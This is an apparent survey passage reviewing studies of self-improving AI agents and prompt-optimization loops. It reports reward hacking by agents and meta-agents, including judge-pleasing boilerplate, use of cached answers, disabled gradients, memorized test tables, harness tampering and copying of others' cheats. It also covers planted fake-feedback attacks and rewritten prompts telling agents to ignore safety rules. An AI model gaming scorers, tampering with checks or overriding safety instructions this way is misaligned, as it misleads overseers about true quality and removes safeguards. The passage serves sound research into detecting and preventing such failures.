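Shao and colleagues compared agents with and without memory, so the longer input alone might have caused some of the change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. Across five models on a set of harmful browser tasks, the average attack success rate was 41% at the start, 53% with experience from harmless tasks and 43% with the length-matched text. The corresponding rates on household tasks were 23%, 30% and 23%. The content of the experience therefore mattered much more than its length.

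Greater competence explains some of the increase. In up to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model and benchmark, the main cause was that the experience had corrected the agent's output format. The agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful task because it couldn't issue a valid command. Most of the other cases involved practical instructions that were harmless in their original setting, such as how to open a container and place something inside.

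A loop closer to prompt rewriting produced a smaller effect. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a fixed meta-agent revised skill documents for 100 steps, using feedback only from harmless tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 9.6 points on average. The share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action rose by 4.9 points, with increases in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The system prompt, which included a safety instruction, did not change.

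In another comparison from the same study, an agent without skill documents refused to microwave a phone. An agent with harmless general instructions recognized the danger but put the phone in the microwave and turned it on.

Agents that edit their own standing instructions can also override earlier safety rules. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal-assistant agents revise their instruction files after ordinary tasks, then compared them with unrevised copies. The revised agents failed 93 of 240 safety tests that the copies passed. Many failures came from a new rule containing words like "always" or "all future", which took priority over the safety text at the top of the file.

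These failure rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the revised agent failed. Across all the tasks they tried, including those where agents revised their memory or tools instead, the revised agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. Even these rates include tasks that the search had adapted to expose failures.

### Why the results differ

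Han and Kim's prompts mostly kept their requirements, but additions to them changed the agent's behaviour. The same happened in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment with SE-Agent, where the original instruction, "You are a helpful Coding Assistant", stayed in the prompt. In both studies the additions helped the agent complete its tasks, so a score for task success would have reflected only the improvement.

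The difference in damage may come partly from what each study measured. Han and Kim measured requirements stated in the prompt, and a correct answer could usually satisfy them all. The malware tests measured refusal, a habit from training that the prompt never mentioned, and an agent can't both refuse a request and complete it. These tests were also very different from the programming tasks that had shaped the memory and workflow, whereas Han and Kim tested on the same kinds of questions they had used in the search.

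None of these differences is a full explanation. The rule to abstain also conflicts with giving an answer, yet it survived. The agents in the skill-document study had a written safety instruction and still became less safe. A precise rule that names the situation and the required reply may hold up better than a general instruction to be safe. Testing this would require putting both kinds of rule in the same prompt before optimizing it.

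The shop's refund rule is precise, which is encouraging, but customers reward the agent for breaking it, as they did in the simulated refund experiment. The shop can check this rule without a judge. It could add tickets about signed-for parcels to its tests and have a program check each trace to see whether the agent looked up the order before promising any money.

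## What happens when the feedback is wrong or planted?

The shop's score leaves out refund checks, but it could still accurately measure which tickets look resolved. Feedback can also be false because of a wrong label, a software fault or deliberate interference. Random errors mostly slow a loop down, but errors biased in one direction can lead the meta-agent to delete good instructions or add harmful ones.

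### Why a small error matters more in a loop

Suppose the shop's agent handles 90 of 100 tickets well, and the judge wrongly fails five of the 90. This does little harm in a single evaluation, because the shop would probably make the same decisions with a reported resolution rate of 85% as with 90%. But a meta-agent works mainly from failures, and a third of the 15 failures it reads are good replies. If the agent improves to 98 good replies and the judge still wrongly fails five, then five of the seven failures are good replies.

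Real checkers can be this unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of scoring errors, mostly in reinforcement learning. It cites an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct, and most of those correct answers differed from the reference only in language, format or notation.

Random errors are the milder kind. Let p be the true share of good replies, a the chance that the judge passes a bad reply, and b the chance that it fails a good one. Then

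measured rate = a + (1 − a − b) p

If the feedback has error rates a and b, the measured difference between two prompts' average scores is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, so the better prompt still scores higher on average as long as a + b is below 1. If both error rates are 20%, a true gain of ten points looks like six. At 40% it looks like two, and at 60% it looks like a loss of two.

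Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) tested these three rates in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*. Their loop rewrote the prompts of an agent that helps people find hotels, restaurants and trains, and they flipped a share of the signals about whether a conversation had succeeded. The results stayed close to those with clean feedback when up to 40% of the signals were flipped, but were clearly worse at 60%. The formula doesn't fully explain the good result at 40%, because detecting a two-point difference would take thousands of conversations. The meta-agent also received comments on each turn, written without the flipped signals, and Lin and colleagues think these comments made up for some of the noise.

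Consistent errors can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models' weights on arithmetic using deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake code with made-up results. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain notation only delayed learning, because the model could change its notation and still be right.

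The loop also leaves in place errors that its checker can't detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes this for models retrained on a checker's verdicts, but the logic also applies to prompts. Suppose the shop's agent gives 100 bad replies and the judge catches 80. If the loop fixes all 80, only the 20 that the judge can't detect remain. The judge then reports no failures, and its miss rate has risen from 20% to 100% even though the judge hasn't changed.

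### A wrong label that deleted good rules

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production. The field report, from September 2026, covers ten sets of test cases. Nine concern contracts and compliance, and the tenth concerns the quality of software code. In one incident, a data fault became a fault in the prompt:

1. Human reviewers had commented on contract clauses, and a program turned their comments into labels. It looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation.
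2. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant.
3. The task agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm.
4. The meta-agent treated the false alarm as the problem to fix and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the task prompt.
5. The agent now agreed with the label more often and did its job worse.

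A more capable judge would not have helped, since the judge applied the label correctly. A held-out test might not have helped either, because labels from the same program could contain the same error. Unlike Egashira and colleagues' model, the agent could satisfy the label only by ignoring the missing clauses.

The evidence has many limits. Wahi's test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. The loops ran for only about fifty rounds in total. The pass rates come from single runs, although repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case. All the models belonged to one family. Wahi is the sole author, and the system is internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the numbers. Wahi also doesn't state how many labels were wrong or how much the score rose. The report is good evidence that such failures happen, but it doesn't show how common they are.

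The incident seems to conflict with Melcer and colleagues' finding that wrong answer keys caused no significant loss. One likely reason is that their loops began with a one-line prompt, such as an instruction to answer the multiple-choice question, which contained no useful rules for bad feedback to remove. Their wrong keys also had little to do with the content of the questions, whereas Wahi's wrong label pointed to a specific rule in the prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

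Melcer and colleagues did find some harm from incorrect answer keys in the validation set, which the loop used to choose between prompts. Accuracy on an arithmetic benchmark fell significantly in one configuration, but the test was exploratory, so this is only weak evidence.

In another of their runs, a false statement raised the true score. The task agent was solving logic puzzles about who is lying, where the answer for a character is occasionally "unknown". A judge without the answer key claimed that all three characters in one puzzle told the truth, although the status of one was impossible to determine. The meta-agent then told the task agent that these puzzles always have definite answers. This was wrong, but the task agent had been answering "unknown" far too often, so its accuracy on new puzzles improved. When the meta-agent had the correct keys, it usually gave milder advice, such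 as trying several approaches before answering "unknown", and the task agent often still gave up early.

### A broken prompt that scored better

Wahi's other incident comes from an early prototype that rewrote a judge's prompt. The judge rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5, and the loop tried to bring those ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The meta-agent replaced the judge's whole rubric with a short placeholder, and the judge then returned prose with no ratings. The program that read the ratings filled in a 3 for every quality without reporting that they were missing. The mean error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt.

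The original judge had given scattered 4s and 5s, while the reference scores were closer to the middle of the scale. An invented example with five codebases shows how a constant can win:

| Codebase | Reference score | Judge's score | Judge's error | Error of a constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
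| Mean | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The judge's scores are too high and somewhat erratic, but the worst codebase gets the lowest one, whereas the constant gives every codebase the same score. Subtracting one point from each of the judge's scores would cut their mean error to 0.4, so they contain useful information that the loop would discard. Counting exact matches wouldn't solve the problem, because the constant matches two reference scores and the judge only one. Measuring whether the scores rank the codebases correctly would reveal that the constant doesn't distinguish between them.

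The rule for missing ratings had unintentionally become part of the score. A similar rule can also penalize a good revision. In another of Wahi's cases, a new prompt asked for a list of findings where the scoring program expected a single object. The agent's findings were correct, but the scoring program crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the loop either stopped or recorded a pass rate of zero and restored the old prompt.

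It is unclear how the gutted rubric was discovered. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it, but also lists it among the rejections by automatic checks, which the team adopted in response to such failures. The reference scores for code quality were also a problem, because senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 codebases in the later benchmark, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the rest.

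In both incidents, the meta-agent could do harm without looking for a flaw in the scoring. Wahi also describes agents that copied stored answers, and the prompt revision that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary.

### Failures that aren't the agent's fault

A failed test may not show what the agent should learn, even when nobody has mislabelled the data. In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that meet each task only once and carry lessons forward in their prompts. The lessons did not consistently improve results on Toolathlon, a benchmark of varied jobs that require many software tools. To look for reasons, Hu built an automated audit of the benchmark's internal files and the agents' traces.

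The audit covered 74 tasks that agents often failed. It identified a problem with the benchmark in all 74 and also a problem with the agent in 35. In the other 39, it found no supported fault in the agent that a new instruction could fix. A meta-agent might still write a rule in response to those failures, because its job is to explain what the agent did wrong.

Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, so the result can't be used to estimate how many Toolathlon tasks are faulty overall. An agent may also have failed a faulty task for some other reason. But frequently failed tasks matter most in a loop, because they keep coming back as examples of what to fix.

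Judges can produce the same kind of false failure. One of Wahi's agents correctly flagged a 36-month contract term that broke the client's rules. The judge failed the agent for not also flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause.

Other checkers err in the opposite direction. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes automatic checkers for agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench, its checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official checkers more often accepted wrong ones. In a loop, rejecting a correct solution would give the meta-agent a nonexistent fault to fix, while accepting a wrong one would hide a real fault. Replacing the official checkers with generated ones could therefore mean fewer hidden faults but more false ones. The generated checkers have not yet been tested inside a self-improvement loop.

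### Planted queries and feedback

An attacker can also corrupt the feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, EACL 2026) compared attacks on the requests a loop learns from with attacks on its scores. The experiments used TextGrad, with GPT-4.1 as both task agent and meta-agent in most tests. The loop started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and ran for 50 rounds of ten requests each.

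The attack success rate is the share of 300 held-out harmful requests that the agent carried out. The table gives the rate before the loop began and the highest rate in any round. Because of rounding, the listed changes don't always equal the difference between those two rates.

| What the loop received | Start | Highest | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, helpfulness score | 7% | 5% | −2 |
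| Harmful requests, helpfulness score separated from safety | 8% | 24% | +16 |
| Harmful requests, correctness score | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Harmful requests, score replaced by a measure of harm | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| The same with GPT-5.1 | 1% | 24% | +24 |
| Harmful requests containing fake feedback | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| The same, with only 10% of requests harmful | 8% | 18% | +10 |
| Harmful requests containing fake feedback, with the defence | 7% | 15% | +7 |

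Harmful requests alone did no damage when the loop used an ordinary helpfulness score. After the first batch, the meta-agent told the task agent to put safety first and refuse such requests. Two other scores gave a much worse result, although nobody had tampered with them. Zhao and colleagues think the helpfulness score also partly rewards safety. The shop's judge only checks whether a ticket looks resolved, so it may offer less protection.

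Corrupting the score did the most harm. The meta-agent still had instructions to make the agent helpful, but the scores it received measured how harmful the replies were. It eventually wrote a prompt that told the agent to ignore its safety, legal and ethical rules and never refuse. A different optimizer, Trace, reached a similar rate of 53%. GPT-5.1 was safer at the start but became much less safe.

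An attacker without access to the scoring system could still raise the rate by 23 points by adding text to the requests that imitated the loop's own feedback. With the correctness score, the same attack raised the rate by 48 points, as much as replacing the score had in the helpfulness setup.

The defence clearly marks where each request begins and ends, so the meta-agent can tell a user's text from real feedback. This simple change cut the rise from 23 points to 7 and kept the average helpfulness score the same as without an attack. It did not fully remove the attack's effect, since the rate never rose above its starting level when there was no fake feedback.

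Each result comes from a single run, and picking the highest of 50 rates could add about three points by luck. So the smaller changes are uncertain, but luck can't explain a rise of 48 points.

The markers also protect only against text that the meta-agent mistakes for feedback. If a customer's message misled the shop's judge into approving a wrong refund, the meta-agent would receive that approval as real feedback, even if the edges of the message were marked. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, but they have not tested this.

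## When does the loop learn to please the scorer instead of doing the task?

The meta-agent that deleted the tax-compliance rules was following a wrong label. Loops can also find flaws in a scorer without a wrong label to lead them there. The acceptance rule keeps any rewrite that scores higher, even if it does so only by introducing a behaviour that the scorer overrates. The clearest case in prompt text comes from a single production system. Most of the measured rates of reward hacking come from loops that rewrite code, and they range from about 4% to 74%, largely because researchers define the term differently.

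### The event to look for

In the framework paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi writes J for an agent's average true quality and Ĵ for its average proxy score. The typical sign of reward hacking between rounds t and t + 1 is then

Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) and J(t + 1) < J(t)

In the strict sense, a loop learns to please the scorer when the proxy score rises while true quality falls. Biddulph and Carroll use this meaning in their experiments on GEPA's prompts. The broader definition given at the start also covers the milder case in which true quality stays the same. The starting prompt may also already contain an exploit, in which case neither the proxy score nor true quality has to change.

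The difference Ĵ − J is the proxy gap. If the shop's judge marks 80% of tickets as resolved and a staff audit finds that the agent handled 60% well, the gap is 20 points. The loop may not have caused this gap, because the judge may have overrated the original prompt by just as much. The shop needs to know how much the gap has grown since the original prompt. It also needs to find the exploit, such as a phrase the judge overrates, because a small fall in audited quality could be due to chance.

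### Keeping the winner is enough

An example from Wahi's paper shows how this can happen without any intent. An agent has five possible outputs, and both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly overrates the two rare ones. A check on ordinary outputs would therefore make it look reliable. Now suppose a simple program draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The averages work out as follows:

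| Outputs drawn | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the good output c usually turns up, so both scores rise. With 64 draws, e has a 27% chance of turning up at least once, and the program always keeps it when it does. The program contains no model that could detect the scorer's error.

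The example also applies when the candidates are prompts instead of outputs. A meta-agent may need far fewer tries than random sampling, because it can read the judge's comments and see which phrases earned approval. Stopping when the proxy score levels off would be too late, because true quality starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising. With other scorers, true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to work on selection that Wahi cites.

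### Two production incidents

The vocabulary case comes from the contract-review work in Wahi's field report. The task agent had to flag clauses that broke company policy and explain why, and a judge compared each explanation with one by a human reviewer. The judge was sensitive to wording and once failed an explanation for lacking a standard phrase, although the agent and the reviewer agreed that the clause was invalid.

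The meta-agent changed the task prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the terms the judge favoured. This revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving defect detection. According to Wahi, nothing in the earlier revisions had pointed the meta-agent towards those terms. The loop did receive failed cases with the judge's verdicts, and the meta-agent probably picked up the pattern from those.

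The size of the jump is uncertain. The test sets with explanations graded this way had at most 19 cases each. Unless Wahi pooled several sets, 23.1% must be 3 of 13 and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15, so the two rates don't cover the same cases.

In the other incident, the task agents themselves exploited the test. In early runs they could reach cached answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis set. Once isolated, the same agent passed 68.1% of them. Across six test sets, the exploited runs all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Isolation also took away the agents' tools, so some of the drop could reflect lost ability. But the agents can't have earned the perfect score on the contract set legitimately, because one of the 47 expected answers was faulty and no sensible analysis would produce it.

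This happened without any prompt rewriting. A prompt-rewriting loop under the same conditions would favour any prompt that made the agent more likely to use the stored answers.

Wahi cites two 2024 papers that had already described reward hacking without weight changes, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* and *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. In the second, models repeatedly revise their own answers rather than a shared prompt.

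### How often loops that write code do it

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in agents that improve code rather than prompts. Their study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, was written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and they reprint it in *SpecBench*. In 43 tasks, the agent sped up GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model. In ten other tasks, the agent improved algorithms for problems like scheduling and packing. It saw results on a few test cases, while the researchers used the full set.

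Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran for 100 steps per task, with three trials per setting. The visible score improved without any real improvement in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs. Longer searches made this worse. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

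These reward hacking rates include more than cheating. Some agents did exploit the test, for example by disabling the gradients that training requires. But the rates also count kernels that run faster on their own yet save no time in a larger program and, on the algorithm tasks, ordinary overfitting to the visible cases.

The study also tried self-critique. At random steps, or after each improvement, the model reviewed the search so far and judged whether it was exploiting the test. The rates of reward hacking were:

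| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, and there is no obvious reason for the difference, so part of that result may be luck. Reviewing every improvement helped with kernels but coincided with much more hacking on algorithms. When the model reviewed its work, it had no new evidence about real performance, and the loop still rewarded the visible score.

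In the main SpecBench experiments, agents wrote 30 larger programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. This gap persisted however long they searched, and the worst gaps often grew. Instead of writing a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Again, a gap doesn't prove cheating. A working compiler built with human guidance passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The difference arose mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which its original tests had never covered.

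In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a narrower kind of behaviour and found much less of it. Their meta-agents had 12 or 24 hours to write a complete agent program for one of five kinds of task, including competition maths and software repair. They could test their programs on practice problems, but the answers and the final test problems stayed on a separate system. After each run, an auditing agent read the code and traces and looked for violations such as stored answers or the use of a forbidden model.

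The auditor flagged violations in five of 117 runs (about 4%), none of which raised the run's test score. Lu and colleagues had checked the auditor against a human on only eight runs, so it could have missed some violations. In those eight runs, the meta-agent lacked the credentials its program needed to call a model, and it broke the rules in seven of them. Yet agents nearly always refused when the researchers openly told them to look for weaknesses in the evaluation, so such a refusal is poor evidence of how an agent will behave when it can't succeed without breaking the rules.

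These definitions explain part of the gap between 4% and 74%. The vocabulary revision at Wahi's company broke no rule, so an audit for forbidden actions could have missed it, but a comparison with true quality would have exposed it.

Exploits can also last through later versions of an agent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined real runs of several systems for harness edits that create false gains or break requirements such as authorization. It found such edits in runs of different agents, often in the ancestry of the best one. If later versions build on an exploit, removing it means undoing more than the latest edit.

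Held-out tasks may not reveal the problem if they share the flaw, as the multiple-choice questions with the telltale option did. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept 21 held-out software-repair tasks the same but changed the formatting of the problem reports and the order of fields in the tools' output. One evolved harness's gain over the original harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81. It apparently relied partly on the original format, though the drop is only one task in 21.

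Selecting agents by score doesn't always increase hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), successive versions of a research agent that rewrote itself hacked less often on kernel tasks, which weren't used to select the versions. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the decline.

### Cheats in the loop's own records

Many meta-agents read traces of earlier attempts, including rejected ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with these records. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

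Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still contains working code for passing a test that no correct solution can pass. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, which was the condition most like a loop's own history, 72 of 84 agents copied it. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

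These agents were solving problems, not writing prompts for others, so the results are only indirect evidence about meta-agents. Still, they suggest that marking an old prompt "rejected: exploited the judge" may not keep its trick out of later prompts.

Passing on notes instead of full records may help keep cheating from carrying over to later problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. But summaries can lose the details a meta-agent needs for diagnosis, as they did in Lee and colleagues' harness search.

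### Is rewriting prompts safer than training weights?

In one comparison, training a model found more loopholes than changing its prompt. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated 32 real regulations with their later amendments removed. A model proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the outcomes. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed, compared with 53.75% for best-of-n selection, 53.44% for an evolutionary prompt search, and 42.81% for repeated prompting with an updated list of closed loopholes.

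Unlike GEPA, none of these alternatives diagnosed failures from full traces, so a stronger prompt optimizer might have done better. Even so, methods that did not change the weights found about half of the loopholes.

Wahi argues that no general ranking exists. The argument starts with how far an agent's behaviour has moved. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original behaviour, averaged over tasks. Suppose the scorer's error on a single output, its proxy score minus its true quality, always lies in a range of width M. Then the proxy gap can change by at most

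M √(d / 2)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result under which a divergence of d means that no event's probability has changed by more than √(d / 2). The average of a quantity with range M can therefore change by at most M√(d / 2).

At the shop, the judge's verdict and the true result are each 0 or 1, so the error ranges from −1 to 1 and M is 2. If a new prompt changes the agent's behaviour by a divergence of 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 20 points. At a divergence of 1.8, the limit for choosing among 16 replies, the formula limits the growth only to about 190 points, which is almost no guarantee.

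The bound is only a ceiling, and a large movement can be harmless. In Wahi's counterexample, an agent chooses among three worthless replies, and the scorer approves only the second:

| Behaviour | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Divergence from start | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 33.3 points |
| Large change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 15 points |
| Small change | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 40 points |

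The large change is about 20 times the size of the small one, but it shrinks the gap because it moves away from the scorer's mistake. A method that can make only the small change is riskier in this example. True quality is zero throughout, so the example shows the gap changing but not quality falling.

If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, the first method's worst possible gap is at least as large as the second's. Whether weight training meets that condition depends on the model and the training method, and a search may never find the worst behaviour a method can produce.

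A limit on prompt length doesn't make the bound usable, because it doesn't limit d. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to replies that begin with "Resolved:", and the shop's agent currently writes one such reply in a thousand. One short line in a new prompt could make every reply begin that way. The divergence would then be at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nearly four times the limit for choosing among 16 replies. To control d, the shop would have to measure the replies themselves. Many online models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate d, but the shop could still run both prompts on a fixed set of tickets and compare what the agent does.

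Wahi also compares simple mathematical stand-ins for the three methods, using the five outputs from the earlier example. One scorer overrates the rare outputs d and e, as before. Another gives the common, worthless output a a score of 0.90, just above the 0.85 it gives the best output. At the strongest setting tested for each method, true quality is:

| Method | Scorer overrates rare outputs | Scorer overrates a common output |
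|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Training weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Selection from 4,096 outputs | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The stand-in for prompts can shift behaviour only in a fixed way and by a limited amount. This keeps it from concentrating on rare exploits, but doesn't help when the output the scorer overrates is already common. The strongest settings are arbitrary, and real prompts don't follow this formula, so the table can't show which method is safest in practice.

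Many systems combine these methods, which can multiply the risks. Suppose one reply in 200 contains a phrase that wins the judge's approval whatever else the reply says. If the shop generates 16 independent replies per ticket and sends the highest-scoring one, about 8% of tickets will have at least one reply containing the phrase. If a rewritten prompt raises the phrase's frequency to one reply in ten, that share rises to about 81%.

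## Can a reader find reward hacking in the rewritten prompt?

A manager at the shop who reads prompt B can spot the rule about refunding missing parcels and delete it. If the shop had trained the same habit into the model's weights, the manager would have no rule to find or delete. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described the hack openly, and removing the description reduced the hacking. But the hacks were simple, and the model checking the prompts was told which hack to look for.

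### The case for strategies in plain language

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so developers who train weights can use a second model to monitor it for signs of reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll point out four weaknesses in this method. Some models answer without reasoning. A model needn't write down a decision that it can make in a single step. Each chain of thought covers only one input, so a habit that appears on rare inputs can stay hidden. Finally, spotting a hack in the reasoning doesn't remove it from the weights.

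A rewritten prompt should do better on all four points. The meta-agent can change the task agent's behaviour only by changing the text, the same text applies to every input, and a person can edit it.

Developers can sometimes make trained behaviour removable, which narrows the contrast in editing between prompts and weights. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with an extra prompt line about a loophole exploited it almost every time with that line and almost never without it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tries to confine reward hacking to one part of a model's weights, which developers can then remove. Its tests include six toy environments with a very small model and a monitor that catches only some of the hacks. Both methods require developers to know about the loophole, or detect some of the hacking, during training, whereas someone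 who had no idea that anything was wrong can still read a prompt afterwards.

### Three flawed scores

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments, meaning sets of tasks with a scoring function, and gave each scoring function a deliberate flaw.

The first uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Half come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, one question asks who Zeus's father was and includes a fake grading script that accepts only "Apollo". The agent scores a point for the hinted answer when there is a hint, and for the correct answer otherwise. There are six kinds of hint, including a remark by the user, a black square beside one option, and an answer the agent supposedly gave earlier.

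In the second environment, a user asks about a delusional or far-fetched belief, for example that a device in their body is transmitting their thoughts. Notes on past conversations show whether this user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. The score rewards the agent for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users a sensible reply, such as one that shows empathy, gives a realistic explanation and suggests talking to someone.

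The third is a word game. The agent must connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. A judge reads the whole reply before deciding whether the links are valid, so an agent that honestly criticizes its chain gives the judge reasons to reject it.

Each environment also has a measure of true quality. It counts only correct answers in the first environment and sensible replies to every user in the second. In the third, it averages two numbers, the chain's score with all commentary removed and a point for genuine self-criticism.

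The task agent was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and GEPA rewrote its prompt with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus as the meta-agent. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model on the same flawed scores with reinforcement learning. GPT-5 judges then checked, for each test reply in which the agent had hacked, whether the prompt or the trained model's chain of thought clearly described the hack. To test the judges, two people each labelled 120 items. The judges agreed with them on 88% of the labels, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%.

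### What the prompts revealed

The highest-scoring prompts were blunt. The one for the black-square hint told the agent to choose the marked option and added, "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." With this prompt, the agent chose the wrong answer on every question with a hint. The highest-scoring word-chain prompt told the agent to call every link valid and never express doubt. The one for delusional beliefs sorted users into believers and sceptics and gave a separate strategy for each. The word-chain and delusional-belief prompts each led to hacking 92% of the time.

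The human labels give a small direct comparison. Each row covers 15 prompts and 15 chains of thought, all from cases where the agent hacked:

| Environment | Prompts that describe the hack (first, second person) | Chains of thought that do (first, second person) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 15, 15 | 12, 11 |
| Trusting users | 11, 11 | 1, 4 |
| Word chains | 8, 7 | 0, 0 |

About half of each sample came from agents that hacked less than 60% of the time, whose prompts describe the hack less often. The gap between prompts and reasoning is greater among agents that hacked frequently. In the word game, the judge found the hack in the prompt for 93% of hacked replies when the meta-agent had instructions to look for hacks, but found it in the trained models' reasoning only 1% of the time. The gap is smallest for misleading hints, partly because the untrained model already tended to mention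 the hint.

The result for trusting users depends more on which model is the judge. GPT-5 found the hack in 45% of chains of thought from the models that hacked most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%, still a smaller share than in the prompts. The two judges disagreed on 18% of chains of thought but only 4% of prompts, because reasoning is often ambiguous. In one example, the model wrote that the user believed the answer was A, looked for reasons why A would be correct, and answered A, but never wrote that it chose A because of the user.

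A reward-hacking strategy is probably easier to see in a prompt than in a trained model, because the prompt has to describe the strategy clearly enough for a model that doesn't yet follow it. A trained model can carry out the strategy without describing it.

### Most runs asked for hacks

The meta-agents seemed to avoid suggesting reward hacks, probably because of their safety training. So in three of the four versions of the experiment, Biddulph and Carroll told them to write instructions that maximize the score, even if those instructions were hacks. They also told the meta-agents that the setting was simulated and that any hacks would help fix the scoring. Asking for hacks could make the main result partly circular, since a meta-agent may describe hacks more openly when asked for them.

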